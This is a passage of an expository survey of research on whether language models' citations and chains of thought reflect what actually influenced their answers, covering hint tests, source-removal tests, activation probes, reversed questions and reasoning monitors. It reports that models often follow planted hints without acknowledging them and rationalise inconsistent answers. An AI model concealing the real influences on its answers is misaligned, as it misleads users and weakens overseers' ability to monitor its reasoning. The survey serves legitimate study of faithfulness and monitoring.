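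For relevant passages the model had not cited, Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the original claim. The added words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. They summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but the combined figure is 145 of 1,123 claims, which is closer to one in eight.

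They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was three percentage points worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, because an agent that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so training might still have a small effect or one that appears only when agents search.

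The larger difficulty is interpreting a moved citation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to cite the passages might reasonably cite one that now contains the words of its claim. The moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model might have learned about Ledger from the article and then chosen the citation by matching words. The experiment shows that citation placement is unreliable, but a researcher has to remove the article to find out whether the answer depended on it.

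### Taking the source away

*The Deterministic Horizon* gives a simple measure for this. If c is a claim and d a document, then

score = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

A score near 1 means the model makes the claim only when it has the document, and a score near 0 means removing the document makes no difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* applies the measure to an imaginary assistant that checks whether companies comply with regulations. A ruling that cites a paragraph passes only if removing that paragraph would change the ruling.

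That requirement is too strict when the assistant has two paragraphs that each justify the ruling. Removing either one leaves the ruling unchanged, so both citations fail the test, even though the assistant may have relied on both. The simple counterfactual account of basing has the same problem with a belief that has two sufficient reasons. A tester can fix this by removing each paragraph separately and then both together.

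Another option is to swap the document for one with different information. If a model reads that the capital of France is Tokyo and answers "Tokyo", the document clearly produced the answer. If it answers "Paris", it may have ignored the document, or read it and sensibly rejected it. Planted mistakes leave the same ambiguity. Invented facts about a made-up company would work better, because the model has no existing knowledge it could use instead.

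To test whether an answer depends on a document, researchers have to change the document before the model answers. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) shows what can happen when the change comes later. Models read a false document, answered "Tokyo" and then had to report whether their answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. Before the models reported, the researchers removed their stored activations for the document or replaced them with those for an irrelevant fact. The models still attributed the answer to the document 100% of the time, even when they could correctly quote the replacement. Their reports may well be right about how they had answered, but evidently don't come from rereading the document. When Qwen3-32B had to repeat the removed document, it reconstructed the text from its answer 26.2% of the time.

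Search agents raise a further problem because a document can matter without containing the answer. Suppose a user asks who was mayor of the city where a certain composer was born. An agent first reads a biography to find the city, then searches for its mayors. The biography doesn't mention the mayor, but without it the agent would not have known which city to search for. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested which documents mattered to such an agent, considering only those it had read. It found that a document's usefulness when judged on its own did not predict its causal effect in a search with several steps. An answer that cites only the list of mayors would be well supported but would omit the biography the agent used to identify the city.

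Users can try removing a source themselves, without access to the model's activations. Suppose a lawyer uploads a contract and asks whether her client can end it early. The assistant says he can, with 30 days' notice, and cites clause 12. She could delete clause 12 and ask again in several new conversations, since answers vary. If the answer stays the same, the assistant may have found the same rule elsewhere in the contract, or it may be repeating what such contracts usually contain. Asking again without the contract would help her tell which. Clause 12 may support the answer either way, but if the assistant was relying on what contracts usually contain, she has more reason to worry that it missed an exception in another clause.

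## Testing whether the stated reasons name the real influence

An answer can depend on every step of a derivation that leaves out what tipped one of those steps. To detect such an omission, researchers have to know what influenced the answer, and the easiest way to know is to plant the influence themselves. They do this in the hint test. The expert's note in the running example is a typical hint, and the test has four steps:

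1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to B.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it credits the hint.

The result is an acknowledgement rate:

rate = (answers that moved to the hinted option and credit the hint) / (answers that moved to the hinted option)

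Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez and colleagues describe one version in which the options in the prompt's example questions were reordered so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on the real question. The pattern never appeared in their reasoning, which supported whichever answer they had picked. Across a set of tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

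### How often models credit the hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates are low, but reasoning models had probably improved on their predecessors. Earlier that year, Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

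In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each of his 498 questions came with a hint toward a wrong option, and the models switched to that option in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

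The choice of judge matters a lot. Young first had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He then tried a method that accepted any chain containing telltale words such as "professor" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You answered this before and chose B" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
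| A hidden label gives B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models disclosed the professor's opinion almost always when measured by the second method, and about half the time when measured by the first. A model can write "the professor says B, but let me work it out", derive B and never admit that the professor's opinion made the difference. Someone reading that chain still knows about the opinion and can discount the derivation accordingly. The keyword figure is therefore a fair measure of whether readers get a warning, while Claude's figure is closer to a measure of whether the model's account is right.

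Many users see only the final answer and never open the reasoning. Young searched the reasoning chains and the final answers for words from the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports similar totals, with only 0.5% of cases mentioning the hint in the answer but not in the reasoning. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, which may be too strong, since a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is misled about the hint.

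Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint to a wrong answer without saying so, then subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint. The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With only 60 questions per model, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between these two is large. Following hints and concealing them also turned out to be separate traits. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was about average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed them most but followed them only moderately often.

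### What silence about a hint shows

If the note changes the answer from C to B and the derivation doesn't mention it, the derivation fails to disclose an influence on the answer. This omission is weaker evidence that the answer came before the derivation or didn't depend on it, because the note may have changed the answer by changing the derivation.

When the biasing feature changed the answer in Turpin and colleagues' experiments, the chains of thought changed too, since they argued for different options. Some accounts of these early experiments overlook this. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* credits Turpin and colleagues with refuting the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. It argues that the experiment roughly held the chain constant because the biasing feature changed the answer without appearing in any chain.

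Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it, let c and c_h be the chains the model writes for each, and let p be the probability it then gives the hinted answer. They calculated

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Adding the hint while keeping the reasoning chain written without it measures the hint's direct effect. Removing the hint while keeping the chain it produced measures the indirect effect. This is much the same as varying the note and the derivation separately, as the causal account of basing requires.

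When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. When a label in the prompt gave the answer outright, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect, which fits a model that takes the answer from the label and then writes reasons for it. When the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the options, the indirect effect was usually larger. The unmentioned hints therefore influenced answers through at least two different processes. The indirect effect may be somewhat inflated, because a chain that names an answer can push the model towards that answer whatever reasons the chain gives.

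Their other main argument is less convincing. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses. They conclude that much of the omission is compression, meaning that the model leaves out the hint for lack of room. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also come close to 0.9 with 16 responses, and a user who reads one response would miss the hint 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found that chains of thought that omitted a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of room.

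*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a simpler explanation for why models leave out the hint. The statements in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach the answer, and mentioning the hint may not help, so the model can omit it. On this view, the hint often nudges the reasoning as the model writes it, rather than the model settling on the hinted answer first and then writing reasoning to defend it.

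If the hint didn't change the answer, we can learn even less from the model's failure to mention it. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a researcher who asks only once without the hint can mistake this variation for the hint's influence. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 hard science questions wrong. When asked again without a hint, it got 16 of the 52 right. If the second prompt had included a correct hint, a researcher could have counted those 16 as cases where the model used the hint without saying so.

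For example, suppose 40 of 100 answers change to B when the note is present, but 10 of those would have changed to B if the question had been asked again without the note. If 15 chains cite the note as a reason, the raw acknowledgement rate is 15 out of 40, or 38%. But the note caused only 30 of the changes, so the true rate is nearer 15 out of 30, or 50%.

### Hints that take some working out

METR objected mainly that the usual hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is B" without writing out any reasoning, so its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about whether it could hide a more complicated process. METR therefore used mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, with whole numbers as answers so that guessing was impractical. It added clues that ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles. One puzzle was a programmer's note that gave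 the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

When the clues were simple, the models often didn't mention using them. But METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't decipher without writing out the steps, and found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate model, o3, then read the reasoning without the prompt and judged whether there had been a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, including when the reasoning never acknowledged them.

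Dhoot and Hao found something similar with hints such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4". Counting from A as 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so this hint points to C. Models seldom followed these hints to a wrong answer, and when they did, they usually wrote out the calculation.

These results are good news for detecting elaborate schemes, but they don't carry over well to the expert's note. METR's models couldn't solve the problems themselves, so when their reasoning relied on a clue, the steps needed to reach the answer were missing. On a multiple-choice question, a model can often give a plausible argument for a wrong option without leaving an obvious gap. METR also had to press the models hard to use the clues, and it thinks the odd prompts probably made detection easier. It expects that the reasoning may not reveal simple behaviour, such as agreeing with the user or letting a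 protected characteristic affect a CV review.

### Reading the influence from the activations

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for the hint's influence inside the model. They used three open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) and four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly already given, or a label marking the correct choice. They hinted at every option in turn and sorted the responses by comparing them with the answer the model gave without a hint:

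| Category | Without the hint | With a hint favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | C | B |
| Resistant | C | C |
| Aligned | B | B |

The supposed earlier answer produced the most motivated responses, and the label produced the fewest. Models resisted most often on algebra questions, where they could check the answer, and gave way most often on common-sense questions.

An aligned answer corresponds to evidence from an independent source in *Murray*, because the model would have given B without the note. But, as with the agents' warrant, that doesn't rule out that the note influenced the answer this time.

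A reader who sees a derivation of B below a hint favouring B can't easily tell a motivated answer, which the hint changed, from an aligned one, which the model would have given anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to tell the two apart, using only responses that didn't mention the hint. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer, and asked whether the hint had changed the answer. A probe that read the first model's activations before it wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe that read them at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrow one for Llama.

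The early probe was also tested on separating motivated responses from all the others, including the resistant ones. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, well above chance but far from reliable. The comparison between the probes and the monitor was also a little uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples while the monitor had only instructions. A stronger monitor might have narrowed the gap.

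The probe's success before the model writes its first word suggests that the model is often already disposed to follow the hint, which is some evidence about whether the conclusion came before the reasons. It doesn't prove that the model has settled on B. The probe may partly detect that the model is uncertain about the question, since an uncertain model is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features affect the answer.

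In a related experiment, they trained probes to recover which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen on general-knowledge questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, probes on the best layers were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% by the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probes generally also recovered hints that the models had rejected, so they weren't simply detecting the model's answer. They show this pattern for only one combination of model, questions and hint. The hint also stays in the prompt, where the model can use it at any point, so low accuracy in the middle doesn't show that it had stopped influencing the model.

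### Asking the question the other way round

A hint test can only find influences that a researcher planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting any. They asked models a question such as "Is X south of Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y south of X?" A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself, and researchers can compare the reasons it gave for each answer.

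Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

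Courts look for pretext in jury selection with a similar comparison, but this one is cleaner because both questions concern the same two places.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and it did worse on the question where that leaning gave the wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had 0.04%, or two pairs.

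The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in the test by Chen and colleagues. That figure is consistent with the 0.04% because it is a share of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which Claude had no trouble with. The reversed questions also detect only a leaning towards yes or no. A model that favoured the more famous of two films without saying so would favour the same film in both versions and pass.

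The order of the names may affect which facts a model recalls, so some contradictions may come from honest reasoning based on a wrong fact. In about half the flagged pairs, the typical model changed only its facts and kept its argument, for example by giving a film a different release date in each version. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes are too convenient to be recall errors, and their probes could partly predict the model's leaning before the reasoning began. The best evidence comes from the roughly 18% of flagged pairs in which the model changed only its argument, because poor recall can't explain those.

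Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs when given a much larger thinking budget, apparently because it found reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

Users can try this themselves. Someone comparing two job applicants can ask a model in one conversation whether Ana is stronger than Ben, and in another whether Ben is stronger than Ana. If the model says yes both times, praising Ana's experience in one reply and Ben's fresh perspective in the other, neither reason explains its answer.

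### Influences that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, went further and searched ordinary conversations for influences nobody had thought of. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt and has a strong model flag anything unexpected. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what makes the behaviour appear or disappear.

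In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The original names had caused the mistake, presumably because "max" and "min" suggest the ends of a range.

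Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of features. They showed another AI a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but one tool described the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes had an easier task, because the researchers knew what the influence was and had thousands of examples to train them on. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may learn more by changing the prompt and running the model again, which cost Karvonen and colleagues a dollar or two per investigation.
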